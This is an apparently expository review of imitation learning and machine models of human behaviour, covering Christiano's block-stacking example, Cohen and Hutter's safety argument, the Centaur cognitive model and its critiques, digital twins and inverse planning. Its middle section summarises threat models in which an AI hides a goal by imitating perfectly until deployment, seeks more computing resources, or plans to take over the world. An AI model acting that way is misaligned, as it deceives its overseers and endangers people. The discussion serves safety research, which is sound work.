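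Christiano also claims that a robot that always fails is the hardest to tell apart from the person. Suppose a judge sees one attempt, which is equally likely to be the person's or the robot's. A fast success must be the person's and a slow one the robot's, so only failures are ambiguous. Christiano's claim is correct if the judge has to state a probability and is scored with the same logarithmic loss as a language model, because a robot that always fails produces the most failures. If the judge only has to name who made the attempt, always failing ties with succeeding 95% of the time. When p is below 0.95, the robot fails more often than the person, so the judge should attribute any failure to the robot. The judge is then wrong only when the person fails, which happens in 2.5% of trials. The error rate is the same at p = 0.95.

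| Measure | Robot always fails | Slow success 95% of the time | Robot always succeeds slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of matching the person | 5% | 0.25% | 0% |
| Divergence of robot from person | 3.0 | infinite | infinite |
| Divergence of person from robot | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Best judge's accuracy | 97.5% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Best judge's average loss | 0.10 | 0.035 | 0 |

None of these measures depends on whether anyone wants the blocks stacked. An imperfect imitator copies what it can, which may be the part of human behaviour that people would most like to be rid of. When a system's abilities differ from a person's, even an accurate model of the person does not guarantee a good imitation. The robot could have a perfect model of the person and predict a fast success with exactly 95% confidence, yet be unable to produce one itself.

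A language model can type any word that a person can, but it may be unable to reproduce what an expert works out over several days, even if it easily reproduces her confident tone. A model that imitated her as closely as it could might then state wrong answers with her usual confidence.

### Repairing imitation

Christiano thinks the only response researchers really understand is to have the system maximise something after all. It could infer what the person is trying to achieve and pursue that, or it could choose actions that a human rater scores highly as attempts at the intended behaviour. The robot would then stack the blocks slowly. However, to infer the goal, the system would again have to distinguish what the person wants from the person's mistakes, and a capable system might find actions that score well without being good.

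Christiano proposes an alternative in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, in which the person makes the task easier to copy. A human, Hugh, and an AI system, Arthur, both attempt the task, and a second AI system, Eva, guesses who made which attempt. Hugh must always succeed while trying to look like Arthur, and Arthur only tries to look like Hugh. In the block example, Hugh would slow down to ten seconds, and Arthur could then match him by succeeding. Arthur never chooses actions for their effects on the world, which Christiano thinks makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely.

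The method can teach only what Hugh and Arthur can both do in a similar way. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, Arthur will not learn to move at all. Hugh also has to understand which of his actions reveal that he is human. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the AI can't. Eva may learn that anyone who collects a star is human. An AI trained to fool her may then chase stars it cannot get and score very few points, even if it could otherwise play as well as the human. If Hugh notices this, he can stop collecting stars, and Eva has to find some other difference. But his play then no longer shows how people normally play, so a system trained on it may perform better but know less about people.

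jessicat (2016), in *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*, suggests another fix, which is to score an imitator more heavily on the aspects of behaviour that matter most. If the score counted only whether the blocks ended up stacked, and not how long it took, the robot could imitate the person perfectly by succeeding slowly in 95% of attempts. It would still knock the pile over in the other 5%, because the person does. Designers would also have to know in advance which aspects matter, and jessicat warns that a system may be acting dangerously to the extent that it does a task differently from a person.

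### Whether a good imitator would be safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a good imitator, unlike the poor ones in Christiano's example, would be very unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. A system that took control and accepted extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, whereas an advanced imitation learner should imitate people well. They do consider reinforcement learning agents that plan far ahead dangerous, because developers train them to be as competent as possible.

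Michael Cohen discussed the block-stacking robot in *Just Imitate Humans?*, an earlier online exchange. He blamed failures of that kind on too few examples or poor learning methods, and expected an imitator to learn whatever human abilities it is capable of learning. His answer does not solve the robot's problem, because more examples cannot make its arm faster. But Cohen and Hutter are concerned only with catastrophe, and a robot that keeps dropping blocks is useless but does not cause one.

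Cohen and Hutter reply to six arguments for the opposite conclusion. David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* raises one of them, the concern that "achieve this goal as well as possible" is often a simpler idea than "achieve it as a human would". A system that prefers simple explanations might adopt the simpler idea, and the best way to achieve a goal might begin with taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter answer that the system has to explain all its data, and nobody in the data plans like that. Even very thorough people, such as chip makers, stop far short of seizing control to make sure they succeed. A system clever enough to take over the world should be able to notice that people don't act this way.

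In the earlier exchange, Krueger called a similar reply a very good argument but was not sure how decisive it was. He suggested that a neural network might discover planning in a sudden step and only later learn the limits people put on their planning. Until then, it could plan better than people do but lack their restraint. Cohen and Hutter's reply is therefore stronger for a system that has finished learning than for one that developers run too early.

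Yudkowsky objects that a system may have to decide what to think about in order to predict well, and that a part that makes such decisions has accurate prediction as its goal. That part might seek more computers to improve its predictions. Cohen and Hutter reply that its actions have never visibly affected anything outside the computation, so the simplest view it could form is that they affect only the computation. It may know a great deal about the outside world, because it has to predict people who live there, but still have no reason to believe that it can change that world.

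A more elaborate objection adapts an argument about *deceptive alignment* that Evan Hubinger and colleagues made in 2019. Part of the system might have its own goal, understand that it is in training, and imitate people perfectly until developers deploy the system. Cohen and Hutter think this deceptive part would have trouble surviving that long. The system must also contain a part that works out what a human would do, and during training the deceptive part only approves that part's answers, which they say a rock could do. Further training should therefore simplify the deceptive part away or repurpose it for something more useful. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, partly because it depends on how developers build the network, and they put more trust in arguments that don't.

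Other critics question the case's starting claim about human beings. One reader of Cohen and Hutter agreed with their conclusion but objected that nobody has taken over the world only because nobody has been able to. We have no data on what people would do with that much power, and some would surely use it to rule everyone else. The reader thinks imitators are likely to be safe because they will be weak. Another reader defended the paper by saying that most people lose interest in wealth and power beyond a certain point, and that hardly anyone would want extinction, which would kill their own families and friends. That is a good reason to expect an imitator of ordinary people not to choose extinction, but a poor reason to expect it never to seek control. A third reader pointed out that some extremists do want mass death, so it also matters whom the system imitates.

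A participant in *Just Imitate Humans?* argued that an imitator must capture people's values and judgment closely to be safe, while a dangerous system could get by with a rough model of them. A machine can play chess, for instance, without modelling people at all. Dangerous systems might therefore arrive before safe imitators. Cohen answered that taking over the world would require a detailed model of how people plan and become suspicious, so both kinds of system would need to understand people about equally well. He also thought small errors about values would do little harm, since an imitator would have to be wildly inaccurate before it stopped caring about human life. Neither had measurements to settle this.

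They also discussed situations that the imitated people never faced. An imitator might, for example, find evidence that it is an imitation, and nobody knows what a person would do after discovering that. Cohen proposed that the system ask the real people to choose whenever it expects to learn much from their answer, and imitate them otherwise.

Even if Cohen and Hutter are right, their conclusion does not cover most current assistants. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all leading language models as reinforcement learning agents that developers keep close to a purely predictive model by penalising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from it. The paper shows that this constraint can fail with advanced agents when the predictive model is an ideal statistical predictor of a trusted person.

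In the block-stacking example, a slow robot's divergence from the person is infinite, because she never stacks slowly. But a predictor based on only a hundred observations of her can't rule out slow stacking, and might give a slow success a probability of 1%. A robot that always stacked slowly would then have a divergence of only 4.6 from the predictor. The extra freedom is welcome here, but the same uncertainty could leave room for something harmful that she would never do. Cohen and colleagues propose a different rule, "Don't do anything I mightn't do", which relies on an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. Running such an imitator exactly would currently take an impractical amount of computation, so developers would have to approximate it.

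## How closely current models match human thought and behaviour

Psychologists have recorded millions of choices that people made in experiments, so researchers can check how closely a system trained by prediction matches them. The best-known example is Centaur, a language model that predicts participants' next choices better than most of the theories psychologists have written for the same experiments. But critics have found that it can behave quite unlike a person when it completes an experiment on its own.

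### Centaur's training and tests

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. They gathered data from 160 experiments, in which 60,092 participants made about 10.7 million choices, and rewrote each participant's session as text. A transcript might describe a choice between two slot machines, then record that the participant pressed J and won 50 points, pressed J again and won nothing, and so on. The researchers trained the model to predict only the participants' responses in these transcripts. They left Llama's parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number, so Centaur still relies heavily on what Llama learned in pretraining.

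The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants, then tested it on the rest and on experiments missing from its training data. One of these experiments changed the story of a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets. Another offered three slot machines, where the closest training experiments had two. A third tested logical reasoning, a subject the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data. The table gives the average loss in each test, followed by the probability the model would have to give every actual choice to produce that loss.

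| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| New story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Third slot machine | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | none |

The cognitive models are mathematical theories that psychologists designed for particular kinds of experiment. Centaur predicted new participants' behaviour better than these models in all but one of the experiments that had a cognitive model for comparison. It also did better than Llama in six further kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games, though one of these six differences could easily be due to chance.

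The comparison is somewhat unfair to the cognitive models. Each had to use the same settings for every participant, whereas psychologists usually fit such models to one person at a time. In the test with three slot machines, the cognitive model also had to use settings from a task with two. Centaur's advantage over Llama isn't affected by this problem and shows that training on human choices helped.

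In one study, participants had to guess what other players would do in four economic games. When Centaur took the participants' place, it guessed correctly 64% of the time when the other players were human, but only 35% of the time when they were artificial players with matching statistics. The real participants had also found the artificial players harder to predict. The 64% is often misquoted as Centaur's overall accuracy. It matches the first row of the table only by coincidence, because that row comes from a different test.

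### Predicting a choice and generating a whole session

In the tests in the table, Centaur was given everything a real participant had done so far and predicted only the next response. A model that generates behaviour has to make the first choice itself, receive the result, choose again, and continue to the end of the session. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can be good at predicting the next response and bad at generating behaviour.

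In one illustrative game, one of two slot machines pays out more often until their odds swap without warning. Suppose a player chooses the first machine 55 times, realises that it has stopped paying, and chooses the second 45 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of her last choice will be right on 98 of the 99 trials after the first. If the same model plays the game, it will choose one machine 100 times, because its choices don't depend on whether it wins.

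Binz and colleagues had run Centaur in this way on three tasks and found that it behaved much like people. In the *horizon task*, a player first learns a little about two slot machines and then gets either one free choice or six. Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. Centaur also tried uncertain machines about as much as people did, which many other language models don't do.

Namazova and colleagues got less favourable results from three tasks, including the same horizon task. People are more willing to try the less promising machine when they have six choices left, because they can still use what they learn. Centaur's choices did not show this effect. The two teams measured different things, and a simulated player could earn as much as people do while choosing in a different order. But that does not fully explain why only one team found human-like exploration, and the disagreement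 is unresolved.

In the game where the machines swap, the first machine paid out 80% of the time for 50 trials and 20% of the time afterwards. Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama did, but when it played the game itself it switched machines less reliably. In some runs it never switched, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama's play looked more like the target behaviour, which the researchers had generated with a simple learning rule rather than collected from people. The rule moves its estimate of a machine's value halfway towards each new result. The test therefore can't measure exactly how far Centaur's play was from that of humans. People do normally switch after several losses, though, so a player that never switches is unlike them.

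The third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was not in Centaur's training data. Players work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes from time to time. Namazova and colleagues compared Centaur with records from 375 students. Centaur kept using old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than the students did. A cognitive model with only four adjustable settings predicted the students' choices better than Centaur did and generated choices more like theirs.

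One likely reason for the gap is that a real participant's record includes her actual choices, even where Centaur predicted them wrongly. If Centaur predicts that she will stay with the first machine and she switches, it can adjust its next prediction. When it plays the game itself, its mistake becomes part of the record, and it may soon be continuing a session unlike any in its training data. This problem matters less for an assistant talking to the daughter with the scan report, because it receives each of her real replies before it has to predict the next one. But to compare two ways of telling her the prognosis by simulating each conversation to the end, it would have to generate her replies as well.

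### What Centaur uses to make its predictions

People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, so a model may be able to predict those choices without understanding the experiment. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested for this on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. One version of the prompt removed the instructions, another removed everything except the participant's choices, and a third replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J, regardless of the rest of the text.

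Centaur did worse in all three versions than with the full text, so it was using some of the removed information. But it still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks without the instructions, and on two of them when given only the choices. A model following the misleading instruction would have answered J throughout, but Centaur kept predicting what the real participants had done, again better than the cognitive models on all four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial patterns.

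The result with the choices alone is their best evidence. The misleading instruction is a less convincing test, because developers trained Centaur to predict people rather than to follow instructions. If a transcript opens with an instruction to press J and then shows a participant pressing other keys for twenty trials, anyone predicting her next choice should conclude that she is ignoring the instruction.

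A check in the supplement to the original Centaur paper also suggests that Centaur relies heavily on a participant's past choices. In two experiments, it predicted people's choices better than any model that treats each choice separately should be able to. When the researchers withheld the participant's history, it did only about as well as the cognitive models, so its advantage on those two tasks came from the earlier choices. This isn't necessarily a fault, since past choices are real evidence about a person, but it isn't evidence that Centaur understood the gambles better.

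The most thorough test used similar models instead of Centaur itself. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller language models on the same 160 experiments and removed information from the transcripts of 27 of them, one step at a time. They measured how much of a model's predictive success survived:

retention = (ln k − loss with the shortened text) / (ln k − loss with the full text)

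Here k is the number of possible answers, and ln k is the loss from pure guessing. With two keys, guessing gives 0.69. If the full text gives a loss of 0.44 and the shortened text gives 0.59, about 40% of the success remains. Oh and Gobet report these averages for eight of the models:

| What the model saw | Retention |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Vague phrases such as "some points" in place of what the participant saw and won | −0.12 |
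| Only the choices and a list of possible answers | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions made little difference, as in Liu and Ding's study. But without the details of what participants saw and won, the models no longer did well, so on most tasks participants' choices alone were not enough. The two studies are compatible because Liu and Ding examined only four tasks, chosen because Centaur did best on them.

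Oh and Gobet attribute about three quarters of the total loss of success to those details. That share may be too high. A model that merely lacked information should score at the level of guessing, a retention of 0, but these models scored lower. Text unlike anything in their training probably also lowered their scores, and the test cannot separate this effect from that of the missing information.

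In another of their tests, which does not have this problem, they shuffled the earlier trials in two experiments without changing the content of the trials. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out from unrelated sets of three objects, so the order was irrelevant, and the models' predictions hardly changed. In the other, each offer of money depended on the participant's previous answer, and the predictions did change. This suggests that the models had learned when order matters and were not just copying the last few answers.

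Whether an experiment was in the training data mattered much more than the size of the model. Across the eight models, the average loss on new participants in familiar experiments ranged only from 0.509 to 0.537. (These figures weight each experiment equally, so they aren't comparable with the 0.44 above.) On 18 experiments from outside the training data, it ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and larger models did clearly better. All fourteen trained models beat the best untrained one on the familiar experiments, but only three did on the new ones. This is partly because the untrained model was as large as any of the fourteen. Still, a low loss on familiar experiments is weak evidence of how well a model will predict people in a new one.

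### How general-purpose models compare

The general-purpose assistants most people use have gone through post-training. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), a follow-up study led by Marcel Binz, used a collection of experiments more than three times as large as Centaur's to compare models before and after post-training. Post-training made the models' choices less like people's in every model family, at every size and with every kind of post-training the study examined. Before post-training, newer models were more human-like than older ones, but post-training reduced that likeness more in the newer models.

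This fits Marks and colleagues' account of the Assistant. The Assistant character may choose the better slot machine because it is trying to be correct, whereas a participant gets bored and tries the other. Asking an assistant what it would choose is therefore a poor test of how well it can model people. Asking it what a participant would choose may work better, but adds another step where the model can go wrong.

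The broadest comparison so far uses CogGym, a system for giving people and AI models the same experiments. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it in *COGGYM* to test 50 models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, on 258 experiments about common sense. Human participants had judged, for example, how much blame someone deserved, what a person in a video was trying to do, or where a falling object would land. Many of these questions have no correct answer, so the researchers compared the models' answers with people's.

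Their main measure is R², the squared correlation between a model's average answers and people's average answers. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. To find the highest realistic score, they split the human participants into two groups and estimated how well human averages agree.

| Kind of experiment | Best model | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
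| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Unreliable experiments don't fully explain the gap between models and people. Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, whose average answers matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models in the study, reached 0.62 on the same experiments.

There is no evidence in these data that the models differ from people because they reason better. In the 11 experiments with reported accuracy, people were right 79% of the time and Gemini 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini also resembled people more closely in the experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. Eleven experiments are too few to settle the question, and most of the others have no correct answers.

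R² can make a model look more human than it is. If people give three drivers average blame ratings of 20, 50 and 80, and a model gives them 40, 55 and 70, the R² is a perfect 1, although the model blames the first driver twice as much as people do. The researchers therefore also compared the full spread of answers, on a scale where 0 means the model's spread is identical to people's. The best models scored 0.10 on text, compared with 0.05 between two groups of people. They got this close only when asked to estimate how a group of people would answer. When a model instead answered the same question many times, it gave nearly the same answer each time.

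Larger models matched people better in all three kinds of experiment. The best scores rose over the two years, but much more slowly than scores on mathematics and programming tests. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers can reward a model automatically for a correct proof, but not for judging blame as people do. Models released since April 2026 may do better. Even so, these results make it unwise to assume that a system able to solve very hard technical problems will predict ordinary human judgments well.

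### Predicting one particular person

CogGym's main scores concern averages, but the assistant has to deal with one particular daughter. Some researchers have tried to build models of individuals, often called *digital twins*. For the 2024 paper *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, gave each transcript to a language model, and asked the model to answer a long social survey as that person would.

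The simulated people gave the same answers as the real ones about 69% of the time. When the real participants took the survey again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only about 81% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the widely reported result of 85%. The adjustment is sensible because a model shouldn't be expected to predict people's answers better than they can themselves. But a model given only each person's age, sex, race and political views reached about 71% on the same adjusted scale, so two hours of conversation added roughly 14 points.

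In a harder test published in 2025, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran 19 new studies on people who had already answered hundreds of questions. They compared each person's answers with those of their digital twin across 164 outcomes. The correlation between the two averaged only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than the people's. Detailed personal information helped predict who would score higher than whom, but did little to help predict anyone's exact answer.

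These two results conflict less than they appear to. As with the emotion tests, a model can agree with most people by giving the typical answer, whereas a correlation measures how well its answers track the differences between people. The surveys also differed in how closely they matched what participants had already discussed. Park's participants had talked about their lives at length, and many of the survey's questions concern attitudes that come up in such a conversation. The later studies included situations that participants had never discussed.

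In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to test whether a model can copy how a person thinks as well as what she produces. They collected papers by 217 AI researchers. A model read a researcher's earlier papers and had to work out how she would approach a problem from her most recent topic, which those papers did not cover. Copying her usual methods or favourite phrases would not be enough, because the new topic called for something different.

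Three senior doctoral students rated the results for 100 of these researchers. They judged that 9% of the attempts by GPT-5.1, the strongest of the main models tested, had nothing to do with the researcher's thinking, 51% imitated her past work, 38% tried to reproduce her way of thinking but failed, and only 2% succeeded. The success rate rose to 4% when the model could read other papers on the same recent topic. Training a smaller model on all the researchers together made its wording more like theirs but lowered its ratings for similarity of thought.

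Another language model automatically rated how far GPT-5.1's attempt shared the researcher's basic assumptions. GPT-5.1 scored 4.26 out of 5 when it had read her papers and 4.08 when it had read someone else's. The personal information therefore contributed little, and most of the score must have come from what AI researchers have in common.

The study has a serious weakness, though. Authors write a paper's introduction after they have had the idea, often with colleagues and to persuade reviewers, so it doesn't record how they came up with it. The raters also agreed with one another only moderately, and a close colleague of the researcher might not have done much better than the model. Gu and colleagues show that current models rarely predict how an individual will argue on a new topic, which is a failure of output mimicry, but their evidence about the thinking behind the argument is much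 less direct.

### Whether similar choices come from similar processes

Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur's internal activity with human brain scans. One data set came from 94 people who each made 300 choices in a scanner. The researchers recorded Centaur's internal activity as it processed the same sessions, then used a statistical method to predict the activity in each region of each person's brain. Although Centaur had not been trained on brain data, its internal activity gave better predictions than Llama's and much better predictions than a cognitive model did.

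This is weaker evidence of process mimicry than it first appears. The method fits a weighted combination of Centaur's internal numbers to the brain's activity, so it can succeed whenever both contain the same information, even if they use it differently. The predictions were most accurate for the part of the brain that controls the right hand, which participants used to press the keys. A model that predicts key presses well should also predict activity there well, however it makes its predictions. In a second data set, of five people reading sentences, Centaur's advantage over Llama was tiny and not statistically significant in any single layer of the network.

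Another test distinguishes two ways of learning. In the *two-step task*, the player picks one of two spaceships. Each usually flies to its own planet but occasionally goes to the other planet, and the player looks for treasure where it lands. Suppose the first spaceship makes an unusual trip to the second planet and the player finds treasure there. A simple learner picks the first spaceship again, because it led to a reward. A planner picks the second, because it usually goes to the planet with the treasure. Psychologists call the first strategy *model-free* and the second *model-based*. People differ in which strategy they rely on, and some mix the two.

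When Centaur generated its own sessions, it produced all three patterns in proportions similar to people's. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts the match but points out that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for evaluating spaceships by where they lead. It may simply have learned what planners' choices look like. But a network can also learn to plan without its designers adding a planner. To find out whether Centaur has, researchers would have to look inside it for something that represents each spaceship's likely destination, change it, and see whether the choice changes too.

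*Centaur: A model without a theory*, by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, makes three broader objections. First, nobody has tested Centaur severely enough to show that it reproduces the effects that matter most to psychological theory. Second, it lacks the most basic limits of a human mind, so it behaves very implausibly when experimenters change a task in simple ways or give it absurd instructions. Third, even if it behaved like a person in those cases, its successful predictions would not explain anything.

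News reports in 2025 gave examples of the second objection. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, while people usually manage about seven, and it could produce reaction times of one millisecond. In the original paper, Centaur's uncertainty about a choice helped predict how long people took to make it. But that analysis used a formula fitted to human reaction times, and Centaur itself has no process that takes longer when a decision is hard.

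The memory result is the best evidence against process mimicry. A system with human-like memory would forget such a list without any training on it, but a language model has access to every digit in its text. It can learn to imitate forgetting in experiments in its training data, but nothing makes it forget in others. Its outputs are therefore most likely to differ from people's where a human limit would matter and the training data contain no examples of it.

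The third objection matters less for an assistant than for a psychologist. An assistant needs to know that a frightened daughter will probably remember only the first few things it tells her, whether or not it can explain why. Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a theory of the mind as the next step, and they used it to improve an interpretable model of how people choose between products. Oh and Gobet also see such models mainly as a guide to how much more of people's behaviour a better theory could explain.

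Their own results give another reason not to infer a process from accurate predictions. With enough added trainable parameters, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted familiar experiments as well as their reconstruction of Centaur, which has 70 billion. The two models may work in similar ways, since both are the same general type of network and learned from human text, but researchers cannot tell from the scores whether they do. Researchers could learn more from experiments designed so that a human-like process and its rivals lead to different choices, as with the list of 256 digits.

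## Ways to model people without copying them

Centaur depends on millions of recorded human choices. Designers can avoid this by writing down a theory of how people choose, training a system with artificial partners, or having it ask people what they want. These methods can need far less human data than imitation, but they all need some knowledge of people.

### Inverse planning

*Inverse planning* starts with a program that predicts what someone with given beliefs and goals would probably do. An observer then reasons backwards from what the person did to the beliefs and goals that best explain it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum used this method to infer where a figure in a maze was heading, assuming the figure knew the whole maze (*Action understanding as inverse planning*, 2009). Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues extended it to people who may be mistaken about the world, and called the result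 a Bayesian theory of mind (*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, 2017).

The main example is a student looking for lunch. He can see a Korean food truck near his office, but not the second parking space round the corner. He walks past the Korean truck to check that space.

In a simplified version of the calculation, his favourite food, either Korean or Mexican, is worth 4 to him and the other is worth 1. He loses 1 by walking round the corner and another 1 by walking back. He is either sure that the Mexican truck is in the hidden space or sure that the space is empty. The observer doesn't know his favourite or his belief, and starts by giving each of the four combinations a probability of 25%. For each one, the program compares the best he could expect from walking on with what he would get by stopping. The formula for noisy rationality,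 with b set to 1, turns the difference into a probability.

| Favourite | What he believes is round the corner | Expected gain from walking on | Chance that he walks on | Probability after he walks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | Mexican truck | −2 | 12% | 9.6% |
| Korean | Nothing | −2 | 12% | 9.6% |
| Mexican | Mexican truck | 2 | 88% | 71.1% |
| Mexican | Nothing | −2 | 12% | 9.6% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. The observer multiplies each starting probability by the chance that he walks on, then divides each result by the total for all four rows. The observer is now 81% confident that he prefers Mexican food and 81% confident that he expected to find it.

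If he finds the Mexican truck and buys lunch there, these figures rise to 97% and 87%. The purchase is direct evidence only about his taste, but someone who prefers Mexican food would probably not have walked on unless he expected to find some, so the observer also learns about his earlier belief. For longer sequences, *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) repeats the calculation at every step and accounts for the chance that the person's beliefs change as the world does.

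In the 2017 study, 16 people watched animations of such walks and rated what the student wanted and what he had expected to find. Across 73 scenarios, the model's answers correlated with the average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. For a version that assumed he always knew the truth, the correlations were 0.72 for desires and zero for beliefs. A simple rule based on the direction he moved did about as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77) but worse on desires (0.62).

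The full model's advantage was clearer when Baker and colleagues changed the question. They told participants which foods the walker preferred and asked them to work out from his path where three hidden food carts stood. The full model's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with participants' answers, compared with 0.61 for the simple rule, even though the researchers had refitted the rule for the new task. Researchers can often apply an explicit theory to questions its designers did not have in mind, because they can recombine its parts.

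However, the student was a triangle on a screen with no real beliefs or desires, so the experiments show that the model's inferences about behaviour are much like people's, but can't show whether they are correct. The researchers also excluded five of their original 78 scenarios because the triangle's path didn't fit a rational agent, and an assistant can't exclude people who behave like that.

Whether inverse planning mimics human thought processes depends on the planner. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2009 that their model was compatible with both theory-theory, in which a human observer applies a theory of rational action, and simulation theory, in which she runs her own planning in reverse. If people in the situation act fairly sensibly, a machine can use any planning algorithm that gives sensible results, even if its steps don't resemble human ones.

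### Where explicit theories run out

A theory of this kind includes only the explanations its designers have given it. In two of the three 2009 maze experiments, a model in which goals could change best matched people's judgments, but the third required a model in which the figure could visit another place on the way. Allowing every kind of goal would create a new problem, because some list of stops can explain any path. The researchers dealt with this by giving complicated goals a lower starting probability.

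Designers may also leave out relationships. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) describes Alice and Bob sharing their dishes at a meal. Under a standard model, the explanation is that each of them wanted to taste several dishes and sharing was an efficient way to do it. Most people would also infer that the two are close. The paper adds relationships to the model as something that makes actions easier or harder, much as a wall makes a place harder to reach.

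The list of possible beliefs can also become too long. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) starts by listing every place the person might think an object is. That is manageable for a few cupboards, but nobody could list everything the daughter with the scan report might believe about her father's illness. Even with a complete list, finding the best plan for someone who is uncertain about the world takes too much computation in general, so programs have to approximate it.

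One response is to learn the theory's details from data. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained a network on the movements of simulated pedestrians among 24 places, such as shops. One part of the network estimates what a pedestrian likes, another estimates which places he thinks are open, and a third predicts his destination from those two estimates and his path so far. A user can therefore change the estimated belief and see how the prediction changes. When the researchers changed it to "he thinks this place is closed", the place became a less likely destination, though the effect was not simple.

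The network predicted destinations about as well as a similar one without this restriction, so representing pedestrians' beliefs and desires explicitly didn't reduce accuracy much. But Doering and colleagues could train it only because the simulation recorded what each one wanted and believed. No such labels exist for real people. We could ask them, but their answers might be wrong.

Another response is to get the details from a language model. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a language model to propose explanations and estimate how likely each action would be under them, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each explanation. The language model could produce a plausible list of reasons why the daughter has asked about parking. The Bayesian step keeps the probabilities consistent without copying people, but most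 of the knowledge about people now comes from a system that learned by predicting, and so imitating, human text.

### Learning people's own decision rules

Inverse planning assumes that people choose roughly as a good planner would. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, start instead from shortcuts that people report using. They model how someone decides which of two patients should receive a kidney. Their model first converts each fact about a patient into a score, and then adds up the scores:

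P(first patient) = σ(total score of first patient − total score of second patient)

Here σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability, often the same function as in noisy rationality. The researchers learn from each person's choices how that person converts facts into scores, rather than fixing the scores in advance. For example, one person may consider how many children a patient has, while another considers only whether the patient has any.

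Suppose a doctor gives a patient one point for having any dependants and one point for having waited more than six years. A patient with one child who has waited seven years gets 2 points, and a patient with five children who has waited five years gets 1. If σ is the noisy-rationality formula, she chooses the first patient 73% of the time. With a weighted sum of, for example, half a point per child and a tenth of a point per year, the patients would score 1.2 and 3.0, and she would be predicted to choose the second 86% of the time.

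The learned rules correctly predicted real people's choices 90% of the time, both in a study with 15 participants and in another with 40. Logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum, scored 90% and 89%. The difference was larger for simulated decision-makers who followed known shortcuts, at 89% against 85%. The researchers could check that their method had found the right cut-offs for the simulated decision-makers, but not for real participants. The main benefit so far is that people can read the rules. One participant's rules, for instance, ignored past crimes and counted extra years of life only when a patient had no dependants. Researchers have yet to test whether people understand and trust rules that a program has learned about them.

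This method brings back some process mimicry, but only in outline. The model follows steps that people describe, such as ignoring a fact or checking a cut-off, but does not copy memory, attention or tiredness. It also excludes some habits by design. For example, it treats the order of the options as irrelevant, so it could not represent the shoppers who preferred the rightmost garment. Cousins and colleagues ask whether such a model captures how people really decide or an idealised version of it.

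The assumption makes an assistant less accurate if it has to predict which garment a shopper will pick. It may help if the assistant is choosing on her behalf, because it treats the effect of a garment's position as a mistake rather than as something she wants. In that case, the designers have supplied one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann consider unavoidable.

### Cooperation in Overcooked

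A system could also learn to work with people without any theory of them. Programs have become extremely good at games such as Go through *self-play*, or training against copies of themselves. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argued that this works in competition because an opponent's mistakes can't hurt the program, but that a partner's mistakes can. In their example of a competitive game, the program chooses a move that earns 3 points against a perfect opponent and 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it chooses a move that earns 8 points if its partner plays perfectly but only 1, the worst possible result, if the partner makes a mistake.

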